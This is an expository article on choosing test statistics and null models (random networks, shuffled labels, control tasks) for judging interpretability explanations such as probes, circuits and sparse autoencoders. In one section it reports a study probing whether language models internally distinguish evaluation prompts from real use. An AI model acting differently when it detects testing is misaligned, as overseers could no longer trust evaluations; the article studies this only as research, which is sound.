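# Choosing test statistics for how well an explanation fits a neural network

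## How is an explanation of a neural network tested against null explanations?

Interpretability methods try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They take a network and some inputs and return an explanation, such as a ranking of the words that mattered most to an output, or a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task. Nearly all of these methods return an explanation for any network, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to tell an explanation that reflects structure in the network from one that the method would have produced anyway. To do this, they can score how well the explanation fits and compare that score with the scores of many explanations from cases where the structure is absent. Statisticians call such a score a test statistic, written T, and the choice of T largely determines what the comparison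 can establish.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

Brain imaging has a well-known precedent for this problem. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish in an MRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which tests every voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, with a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight voxels would pass that threshold by chance, so a handful of hits is not evidence that the fish was responding to the photographs. When the team corrected for multiple comparisons by tightening the threshold to allow for the number of tests,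 no voxel passed, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) looked for sentiment in a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The copy had BERT's architecture but no training. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its internal representation over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the averaged vectors vary most, correlated with the sentiment labels (positive or negative). A simple classifier trained on the vectors also predicted the sentiment of sentences held out from its training (cross-validation), with what the team calls nontrivial accuracy.

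A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, because they are a few hits among many tests, as in the salmon study. It doesn't help with the classifier, whose accuracy is a single score on held-out sentences. That accuracy is probably genuine and would recur on new sentences, because an untrained BERT still turns different words into different vectors, and the average over a sentence keeps some trace of whether it contained "awful" or "wonderful". It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about sentiment, but only a comparison with other untrained networks shows this. Méloux and colleagues collect similar reports about other methods, including heat maps of important pixels that still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights.

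### The basic terms

A network computes its output in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. For a given sentence, each layer of BERT produces one vector of activations per token (a word or part of a word).

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The classifier in the sentiment example is a probe. The network stays fixed while the researcher trains the probe. The usual score is test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right.

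A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesized to carry out a particular task. In a language model, the components might be attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

An attribution score estimates how much one input feature or internal component contributes to an output. Many methods calculate it from gradients, which describe how the output responds to a very small change. Such a score is a prediction about larger changes and can be wrong.

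A researcher can check such a prediction by altering the feature or component, running the network again and recording how the output changes. That change is the intervention effect. Ablation is an intervention that replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. To score a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how closely the output still matches the full network's. This is the circuit's behavioural fidelity, which the literature often calls faithfulness.

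### The procedure

Méloux and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2025 and later revised it as a position paper. An appendix in the current version describes a test that works for any interpretability method M. The test needs M, T and null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the structure that the explanation is supposed to describe.

1. Run M on the trained network to get an explanation, and compute its score, T_obs.
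2. Draw B null models, for instance B copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Run M from scratch on each null model. Each run returns a null explanation, and T gives it a null score.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

The B null scores form the null distribution. The p-value is the share of the B + 1 scores, including the observed one, that are at least as high as the observed score.

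Suppose a researcher draws 20 null models and none scores as high as the trained network. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. If the researcher instead draws 100 null models and three match or exceed the trained network's score, p = 4/101, or about 0.040. The second p-value is lower despite those three models because the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 with 20 draws and 1/101, or about 0.0099, with 100.

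Because of this floor, a p-value reveals little about the size of the gap, and researchers report an effect size next to it: the distance between the observed score and the null scores. They can give it in raw units or in null standard deviations, as

z = (T_obs − mean of null scores) / (standard deviation of null scores).

For example, if a probe had 80% accuracy and its null counterparts averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect would be 10 points and z would be 5. If the null accuracies instead averaged 79%, with a maximum of 79.9%, the effect would be only 1 point, but twenty null draws would still give p = 0.048.

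Without the added ones in the formula, the p-value is the plain share of null scores at or above the observed one, which is zero whenever no null score is that high. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using this share rejects true null hypotheses too often. For a continuous statistic and a threshold α, the false-positive rate becomes (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With B = 20 and α = 0.05, that is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. The paper was concerned with genomics, where running 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene has any effect. No later correction for multiple testing can remove these zeros. An interpretability study that tests every component of a large network faces much the same problem.

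### Why the guarantee holds for any statistic

A test controls false positives if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α for every threshold α. The formula achieves this whenever the observed score and the null scores are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) defines draws as exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

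If all B + 1 scores are exchangeable and ranked from highest to lowest, the observed score is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 places. With B = 100 and no ties, p is at most 0.05 exactly when the observed score is in the top five, which has probability 5/101, or 0.0495. Ties don't invalidate the test, because the formula counts every tie against the explanation, which can only raise p. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Models via Exchangeable Sampling* (2023) handles ties in its proof by grouping equal scores. If n of the B + 1 scores share a value, the observed score has that value with probability n/(B + 1).

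With 19, 99 or 999 draws, the false-positive rate at the 0.05 level is exactly 0.05, as *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* points out. For most numbers in between, it is somewhat lower. As a result, adding draws can reduce power, the probability that a test detects a real difference from the null. With 19 to 38 draws, the test rejects at the 0.05 level only if no null score reaches the observed one, which is less likely with 38 draws than with 19. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) analyses this effect for permutation tests. Either 19 or 39 draws is therefore a better choice than 30.

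The test's false-positive guarantee holds whatever T measures, provided T is chosen in advance. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, state it for any prespecified statistic, given independent null draws. If T were the output of a random number generator, the false-positive rate would still be 5%, but the test would also reject 5% of the time when the network had learned a great deal, so it could not detect learning. If T were the sum of the squared weights, the test might separate a trained network from untrained ones very well, but a rejection would be no evidence about sentiment. The choice of T therefore determines the test's power and what a rejection means. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher tries several statistics and keeps the one that gives the most favorable result.

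Null draws can each have the right distribution without being exchangeable with the observed value. In an example from Barber and Ramdas, the sampler starts from the observed value, and after one step each draw has a correlation of −0.8 with it. A high observed value therefore tends to produce low null draws and a small p-value. Their set-up implies that a nominal 5% test with many such draws rejects a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time. They prove a weaker bound, a false rejection rate of at most 2α for a test at level α, for cases where the observed value and each null draw are sampled independently given some shared hidden variable.

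Networks with independently drawn random weights don't have this problem. Partially trained checkpoints, which Méloux and colleagues also list as possible null models, are more doubtful. Each checkpoint in a training run develops from the previous one, and the final network develops from them all, so a p-value computed from them doesn't automatically have the guarantee. Méloux and colleagues also slightly overstate the case when they write that, with full reinitialisation of the weights, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain", because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to one untrained network in twenty.

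### Rerunning the whole method

In step 3, reusing the probe that the researcher trained on the real network would save computation but make the observed score look misleadingly impressive. That probe was fitted to the real network's activations, so it would do badly on a random network's.

Most interpretability methods search through many candidate explanations. Training a probe means picking the weights that fit best, and circuit discovery picks from an enormous number of subsets of the network's components. A wide enough search finds a decent score even in noise, so the null scores must come from an equally wide search. Researchers generally need to rerun the whole method for each null draw, including the choice of layer, the tuning of the probe's settings and the cut-off for including a component in the circuit. If a paper reports the best accuracy across 12 layers, each null score must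 also be the best across 12 layers.

In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues describe a closely related mistake, which neuroscientists call the non-independence error. An analyst selects voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then reports how strongly those same voxels correlate with it. The selection favours voxels in which noise happened to raise the correlation, so the reported figure is inflated, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove the inflation.

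Rerunning takes B + 1 times as much computation as a single run, which is trivial for a linear probe but can be a problem for circuit discovery in a large model. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is usually tolerable. Nobody has to retrain the network, and 20 draws are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. Several kinds of null model also take at most one forward pass to produce, for example by reinitialising a single block of layers or shuffling the labels. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

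### Three sources of null explanations

A researcher can remove the claimed structure by randomising the network or shuffling the labels, or can leave both alone and pick explanations of the trained network at random. Each method tests a different null hypothesis, so a result that is significant under one may not be significant under another.

With randomised networks, the null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of untrained networks. Training changes the weights, and the test checks whether that change affects T. Rejection shows only that the trained network differs from untrained ones on T. The explanation may still be wrong, or the network may not use the property that a probe found. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar for interpretability". The comparison is still useful because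 it removes the part of the score that the architecture and the input produce without training. In three probing experiments on BERT and Pythia (a family of open language models), it shrank the effects that Méloux and colleagues had measured against random guessing. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, for instance every layer except the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has acted on them. The test then takes the unrandomised part as given, and a rejection applies only to the rest.

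Shuffling labels suits methods that use labels, such as training a probe. The researcher leaves the network and its activations unchanged, randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, retrains the probe and computes its accuracy on the shuffled labels. This shows how high accuracy can get by chance with that many examples and that balance of classes. The null hypothesis is that the labels have no relation to the activations, and rejecting it shows that the activations carry some information about the labels. A probe on an untrained BERT would probably pass this test on film reviews, because the words of a review are related to its sentiment and random layers preserve some information about the words. Shuffling labels therefore doesn't prevent the misreading in the untrained-BERT example.

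According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the p-value formula is exact when no two random shuffles are equivalent to each other and none is equivalent to the original arrangement. Phipson and Smyth show that when shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value that is too high, by about 2% at the 0.05 level if the statistic has only 1,000 possible values. With hundreds of sentences, repeats hardly ever occur. A more practical danger is that the examples are not interchangeable. If several sentences come from the same review, they share a label, and shuffling sentence by sentence destroys this dependence.

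Researchers don't need to rerun the method when the null explanations are random explanations of the same trained network. They draw random circuits of the same size, or shuffle the attribution scores among the features, and score each result on the trained network. The null hypothesis is that the method chooses no better than chance from these explanations. Rejecting it is a modest achievement for a method that searches for circuits with high fidelity. The test also doesn't show whether the method would have found an equally good circuit in an untrained network.

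### What a statistic contains

Behind any T stand three choices, which Méloux and colleagues write as a triple (μ, E, D). The first symbol, μ, is a distribution over queries, meaning well-defined questions about the network. A query can be observational (what does the network output on this input?) or interventional (what would it output if someone set this component to zero?). E is the class of explanations that the researcher allows. D measures the error between the true answer to a query and the answer that an explanation predicts. Each explanation e thus works as a simplified stand-in for the network, and its average error is

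L(e) = average over queries q drawn from μ of D(q(C), S_e(q)),

where C is the network together with its inputs, q(C) is the true answer, and S_e(q) is the answer according to e. Low error means good fit, so T runs the other way. For a probe, with D equal to 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, T = 1 − L is simply accuracy.

| Explanation | Queries (μ) | Allowed explanations (E) | Error (D) | Statistic (T) |
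|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear or other small classifiers | Wrong predictions | Test accuracy |
| Circuit | What is the output after ablating everything outside the circuit? | Subsets of components and connections | Distance between the two output distributions | Behavioural fidelity |
| Attribution scores | How does the output change when someone alters a feature or component? | One score per feature or component | Disagreement between scores and measured effects | Correlation |

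Attribution fits the scheme least well. A correlation is computed from all the scores together, rather than by averaging separate errors. It also ignores scale, so doubling every attribution score leaves it unchanged. The correlation can therefore be perfect even when every score gives the wrong effect size.

Writing out the triple shows when two numbers with the same name measure different things. A larger probe enlarges E, and its accuracy may rise with no change in the network. Ablating with averages instead of zeros changes the queries, so the two resulting fidelities measure different properties of the circuit. The triple also lets us define an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one in E with the lowest error, apart from symmetries the researcher has agreed to ignore. A small p-value does not guarantee identifiability, because two incompatible circuits can both beat every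 null score.

No triple is correct in itself. Méloux and colleagues concede that researchers can choose one that favours their preferred explanation, and ask only that they report the choice. Reporting it is a weak safeguard unless researchers also choose the triple before they see the results.

### Demands on a good statistic

Above all, T has to measure what the researcher claims. A probe's accuracy can support the claim that activations contain information about sentiment, but however far it exceeds the null scores, it can't show that the network uses this information to produce its output, because that is a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Méloux and colleagues list this mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as one of four ways interpretability findings fail. A significance test is least able to catch this one, since the p-value is still valid for the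 quantity that was measured.

The researcher must also be able to compute T on the null. If T is the share of the network's task performance that a circuit preserves, computing it on an untrained network means dividing by almost zero, because that network has almost no task performance. If T relies on human judgement, such as whether a component "looks like" a sentiment detector, the person who judged the original explanation must also judge 20 or 100 null explanations, without knowing which is which. T must also be able to change under the null. One proposed null model randomly rotates a layer's activations. A linear probe retrained on the rotated activations can reach the same accuracy as before, unless its regularisation or preprocessing favours particular coordinates. When the accuracies match, every null score ties with the observed one, and p = 1 regardless of what the network has learned.

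Finally, T should keep the same scale on the null. Accuracy keeps its scale if all probes are tested on the same held-out sentences, because they then share the same chance level. The distance between output distributions often changes scale, because an untrained language model tends to give nearly the same output distribution for every input. Ablating most of the model therefore changes little, and almost any circuit appears to match the full network. A circuit in the trained network has much more to reproduce, so it can score worse than these null circuits while capturing far more of what its network does. Researchers can rescale each distance by dividing it by the distance that results from ablating everything, but that divisor is itself close to zero on an untrained network.

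## What does a probe's test accuracy show, and what should it be compared with?

The usual test statistic for a probe is test accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. Accuracy on the training examples can be worthless. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Meta's open language model Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests for mildly objectionable text, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question and mostly just answered the others. Jalal-Kamali then trained a linear probe to predict which requests would lead to a question, using the 8,192-entry activation vector at the last token of each prompt. With that many inputs and 100 examples, a linear probe fits its training data perfectly even if the labels are meaningless.

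To address this, Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the examples into five parts, training the probe on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every part has been the test set once. Jalal-Kamali also used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, because a probe that always predicts the larger class would score 0.58 here on ordinary accuracy instead of 0.5.

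If the property is a number, such as a city's latitude, the probe is a regression and the statistic is usually R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0.

### What the number depends on

Test accuracy estimates how well a given kind of probe, trained on a given number of examples, would do on new examples of the same sort. It therefore depends on the probe as well as the activations. Suppose a label depends on whether two activations have the same sign. A linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, would score about 50%, while a small nonlinear network could get close to 100% on the same activations.

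A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the input does. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could do at least as well on the raw text as on any layer. It is therefore misleading to say that high accuracy shows a layer "contains" the property. Layers differ in how easily a simple probe can extract the property, which is why researchers usually keep probes small.

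One check is to reduce the number of parameters in the probe and see whether it stays accurate. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes to detect whether a passage expressed ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. They used principal component analysis to compress the activation vectors, which have 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, one of their models. They computed the components from text they had collected before choosing any concept, so the compression could not favour the labels. Probes with fewer than 80 parameters still had good accuracy, which makes it less likely that the probes were computing the concepts themselves instead of reading them from the network's activations.

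### Information that a network holds but does not use

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested this in 2021 by training models to judge how two sentences relate. In the training data, a linguistic property such as verb tense could not help with the judgement. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, and much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the property mattered to the task.

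Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed the same year, addresses this gap by removing the property from the activations, running the rest of the network and measuring how much the predictions change. If they barely change, the network was probably not relying on what was removed, even if the probe was accurate.

Jalal-Kamali did something similar after training the probe on Llama. The first step was to average the activations for the requests that led to questions, subtract the average for the others, and scale the difference to a unit vector v. The second was to replace every activation vector h, at all 80 layers, with

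h − (h · v)v,

which leaves nothing along v for later layers to read. Jalal-Kamali did this twice, each time finding v on one half of the requests and testing it on the other. Over the two halves, the number of clarifying questions fell from 44 in 100 to 14. When the removed direction was random, the number was 42, although most of the responses changed in wording. This is good evidence that Llama uses information along v when it decides whether to ask a question. The evidence comes from the ablation, though, and v is a difference of averages, not the weights of the probe. The probe's contribution was to suggest where to look: v came from layer 40, in the middle of the range where accuracy was highest.

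Adding v to the activations also works. At the largest strength Jalal-Kamali tried, it raised the rate of questions from 40% to 86%. This is weaker evidence about how the network normally operates, because a large enough addition could activate a mechanism that the network rarely uses on its own.

### Chance and random directions

The easiest comparison is with guessing, which scores 50% when two classes are equally common and the larger class's share when they aren't. This baseline is very easy to beat. With 1,000 held-out examples and equally common classes, guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so 54% would already be significantly better than guessing. A probe for almost any property related to the words of a text would beat this baseline, because activations depend on the words.

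A slightly more demanding baseline replaces the probe's weights with a random direction in activation space. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used it in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which studies whether six open models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a test or ordinary use, for example by mentioning an AI evaluator or a real user. The average difference in activations between the two gave the probe direction. They scored 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 real user prompts from the WildChat collection. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probe scored above 0.7 in at least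 one layer of every model, while random directions stayed around 0.5 at every layer.

The random directions' average AUROC of 0.5 is uninformative here. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so random directions average 0.5 even when the two groups of prompts are easy to tell apart. The spread is informative, and Heidari and colleagues report that it was narrow, so their direction is better than an arbitrary one. The comparison doesn't show what their direction detects, since MASK and WildChat prompts differ in subject and style as well as in whether they are tests. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. The prompts were still separable, but on this benchmark the direction tended to give higher "test" scores to the prompts that weren't tests.

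Comparing the probe with random directions was more informative when the same researchers tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted how strongly the model's output showed awareness of being tested, as rated by another language model. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. A probe can therefore separate two sets of prompts but barely predict what the model will write in response to a particular prompt.

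### Shuffled labels

Comparing a probe with a random direction ignores the fact that only the probe was fitted to data. Shuffling the labels corrects for this because the researcher retrains the probe on each shuffle, so the retrained probes can fit noise as easily as the original could.

Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of how strongly to penalise large weights. With the real labels, balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffles, for a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The accuracy at layer 0 was 13 points above chance but did not beat all the shuffles, so with only 100 examples, a probe can evidently score that high by fitting noise.

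Beating the shuffles shows that the activations are related to the labels. But they may be related only because both depend on the prompt, since almost anyone would respond to an ambiguous request with a clarifying question. To estimate how much the prompts alone could explain, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. It reached 0.72. The large model's best layer exceeded chance by 37 points, so 22 of those points were available from another model given the same prompts. The remaining 14 or so points are a better measure of what is specific to the large model, although, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges, it may simply represent the prompts in more detail.

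### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising words. If "dog" is a noun every time it appears in the training data, a probe that recognises "dog" will tag it correctly in the test data without using any information the network has computed about grammar. Ordinary shuffling doesn't detect this, because it gives each occurrence of "dog" its own random label. The probe then has nothing consistent to memorise, and its accuracy drops to around chance.

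John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure memorisation. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it for every occurrence, in the training data and the test data alike. "Dog" might always be class 7 and "runs" always class 3. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only do well by learning which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined

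selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe and a larger one both tag 95% of words correctly, but the linear probe gets 65% on the control task and the larger one gets 90%. Their selectivities are then 30 and 5 points. The larger probe's 95% is much less informative, because that probe can do nearly as well on arbitrary labels. In part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a pre-BERT language model, Hewitt and Liang found that linear and multilayer probes had similar accuracy but the linear ones were far more selective.

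A control task needs inputs that recur. A film review usually appears only once in a dataset, so giving each review a fixed random label leaves nothing to memorise that would help on the test set, and the control task becomes the same as shuffling. Some researchers also use the term more loosely. Abdelwahab and colleagues apply it to a version of the shuffling test, in which they randomise the labels or the input tokens for training and then test the probe on the original test set. A sharp drop in accuracy shows that the probe needed a real relation between activations and labels, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

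Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on two sets of labels, using the same trained activations for both. It therefore can't separate what the network learned in training from what the architecture and input would have provided without training.

### Randomly initialised networks

To get a baseline for a probe's test accuracy, researchers train the same probe on networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues did this in three experiments, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation.

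They first repeated their analysis of sentiment in film reviews on pretrained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and a linear probe on each layer's averaged activations. Every layer of the pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 reinitialised copies. At the 0.05 level, this means that for each layer at least five of the random networks did at least as well as pretrained BERT. The effect size relative to the random networks rose in the later layers, so training may have contributed something there that the test couldn't confirm.

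The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text. For each layer, a separate logistic regression predicted each token's tag from its activations. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. The effects were large against a baseline that always predicts the most common tag, but they shrank substantially against random networks, and only the middle layers remained significant. Most words have one usual part of speech, so an untrained network that merely keeps different words distinct gives the probe most of the information it needs. The middle layers presumably add information from context, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

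In their last experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated an analysis by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations, as evidence that such models represent geography. Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open model. They averaged its activations over the tokens of each place name and predicted latitude and longitude from the averages with a linear regression. For the null models, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything after them.

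The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Names contain many regional clues, which makes this result less surprising. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The pretrained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the gap was about 25 null standard deviations by the last layer.

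The z of 25 describes a modest improvement. It is so large because the random networks all scored nearly the same, which made the standard deviation in the denominator tiny. In a case like this, the raw difference in R² is more useful than z. The random networks' R² also falls from layer to layer, which lowers the baseline for later layers. A pretrained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random networks' 0.38, even though geography would be harder to read from that layer than from the embeddings. A claim that later layers build up a representation of space therefore needs a comparison with layer 0 as well as with random layers.

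### What it means when a probe fails to beat a random network

Probes for sentiment did well on BERT, but probes on random networks did equally well. This result does not show that BERT has no information about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about part of speech. The layers that failed their test still carry the information, because much of it is already available from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much easier the property is to read after training.

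The increment may be real even if the test doesn't detect it. The random networks may vary too much for a small gain to stand out, or 1,000 sentences may be too few to measure accuracy precisely. Averaging activations over the sentence may also hide what training added. In "not good at all", the trained network might combine "not" with "good" in the activations of one token, but the average mixes that token with all the others. A probe on a single well-chosen token, or a nonlinear probe, could give a different result. BERT can easily be fine-tuned to classify film reviews well, so it would be surprising if its pretraining didn't help with sentiment.

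The test is more informative when the property is hard to infer from individual words, and Méloux and colleagues suggest adding such a task as a contrast. A random network's activations would then contain little information the probe could use, so the probe should be clearly more accurate on a trained network that had learned the property.

### When the comparisons disagree

A probe's score can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, ran several of them on models pretrained on EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The largest, REVE, had been pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. Zare left the models unchanged, trained probes on their activations to make diagnoses, and again scored the probes with AUROC.

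One task was to detect seizures in recordings from 23 children with epilepsy. The probe on REVE scored 0.793, compared with 0.691 for a fully random copy of REVE and 0.505 for random features of the raw signal. According to Zare, the result depended on both the pretrained weights and the correct labels. But a conventional classifier using expert-designed features scored 0.739, and the 95% confidence interval for REVE's advantage over it ran from −0.36 to 11.22 percentage points. Pretraining seems to have improved on a random network, but with only 23 patients, it's unclear whether it improved on older methods.

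The random network did better on a Korean dataset of 1,187 recordings, where the task was to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. Pretrained REVE scored 0.570 and the random copy 0.667. The random copy's higher score suggests that pretraining made the relevant information harder to decode with a linear probe. A researcher who compared 0.570 only with a shuffled-label baseline would probably have found that it beat the baseline, and could have reported that the model had learned something about dementia. Simple hand-designed features reached 0.734 in the main analysis, ahead of all five pretrained models.

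Zare also trained probes to identify which of two datasets a recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for every model and fell to about 0.5 when the labels were shuffled. So a probe can score perfectly and pass the shuffling test by detecting differences in equipment, processing or patient population. If all the healthy recordings in a study came from one hospital and all the dementia recordings from another, a perfect score would reveal very little about dementia. Comparison with random networks may not expose this problem either, since the pretrained network could be better at telling the hospitals apart. To avoid it, researchers need to get both classes from the same source. The seizure task came close to this, because its seizure and non-seizure segments came from the same recordings.

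### The floor for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use probe accuracy to judge other interpretability methods, and random baselines again score surprisingly close to the methods being judged. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder determines which entries, called latents, are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept. In sparse probing, a researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, and trains a probe on that latent alone. High accuracy is supposed to show that the autoencoder has isolated the concept.

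Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In their headline comparison, sparse probing accuracy was 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.69 for the partly random ones.

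Some random versions are stricter tests than others. In one configuration, fixing the decoder's directions at random gave an accuracy of 0.70, the same as full training. But a probe on the latents reads the output of the encoder, which could still learn. Fixing the encoder's directions is a better test because training can then adjust only the thresholds at which the latents become active and the decoder, which the probe doesn't read. That version scored 0.65 in the same configuration, where guessing would score 0.50. Random encoder directions were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the ordinary autoencoder's advantage over guessing.

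Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The shared input also matters, because every version used activations from the same trained language model. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, and if sentiment is easy to read from them, some of 73,728 random directions will capture a fair amount of it. The random autoencoder is therefore a null for what the dictionary learned. It can't show whether Gemma itself learned the concept; testing that would require a randomly initialised Gemma.

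These differences are also close to the noise in the benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran sparse probing five times on one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed. The mean was 0.722 and the standard deviation 0.009. Chanin calculates from this that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. If that threshold carries over to the other autoencoders, the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 could be noise, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.65 probably isn't. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 datasets instead of five, lowers the threshold to 0.004.

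Sparse probing accuracy can still track a dictionary's quality despite the high floor. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known, and measured how closely each dictionary matched those features. Across the 35, the rank correlation between this match and single-latent accuracy was 0.70 for features that the dictionaries had room to learn and 0.01 for rarer features that they didn't. But accuracy saturated when the probe could use 16 latents. Nearly every autoencoder then scored above 0.99, although their average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

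## When should a probe be scored by something other than accuracy?

Accuracy counts each held-out example as right or wrong, so with 40 examples it can only change in steps of 2.5 percentage points. It also depends on a threshold. A binary probe usually outputs a probability, and researchers count anything above 0.5 as a "yes". A probe that ranks every example correctly but assigns them all probabilities below 0.5 therefore scores no better than one that always answers "no". And when one class is much larger than the other, a probe can get high accuracy by always guessing that class.

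Accuracy also leaves out how confident the probe was. Suppose probes A and B each classify 100 examples, 50 from each of two classes, and each makes ten mistakes per class, for an accuracy of 80%. When A is right, it gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while B gives it only 0.6. When they are wrong, both give the true label 0.4. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability of the true label), and lower is better:

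A: −(0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.27

B: −(0.8 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.59

Giving both labels 0.5 every time would score ln 2, or 0.69, so by this measure B is only slightly better than chance. Part of the gap between A and B arises because B is underconfident. It puts 0.6 on its preferred label every time, although that label is right 80% of the time. Raising every 0.6 to 0.8 would cut its log loss to 0.50 without changing any answers. The rest of the gap arises because A is less confident when it is wrong, while B is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

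### How much power does accuracy lose?

Testing a probe against shuffled labels amounts to testing whether the activations of the two classes have different distributions. Statisticians have more direct tests for this. Location tests compare the group means, and the classic one uses Hotelling's T²:

T² ∝ (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean vectors of the two classes and S is their pooled covariance matrix. T² is a squared distance between the means, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction.

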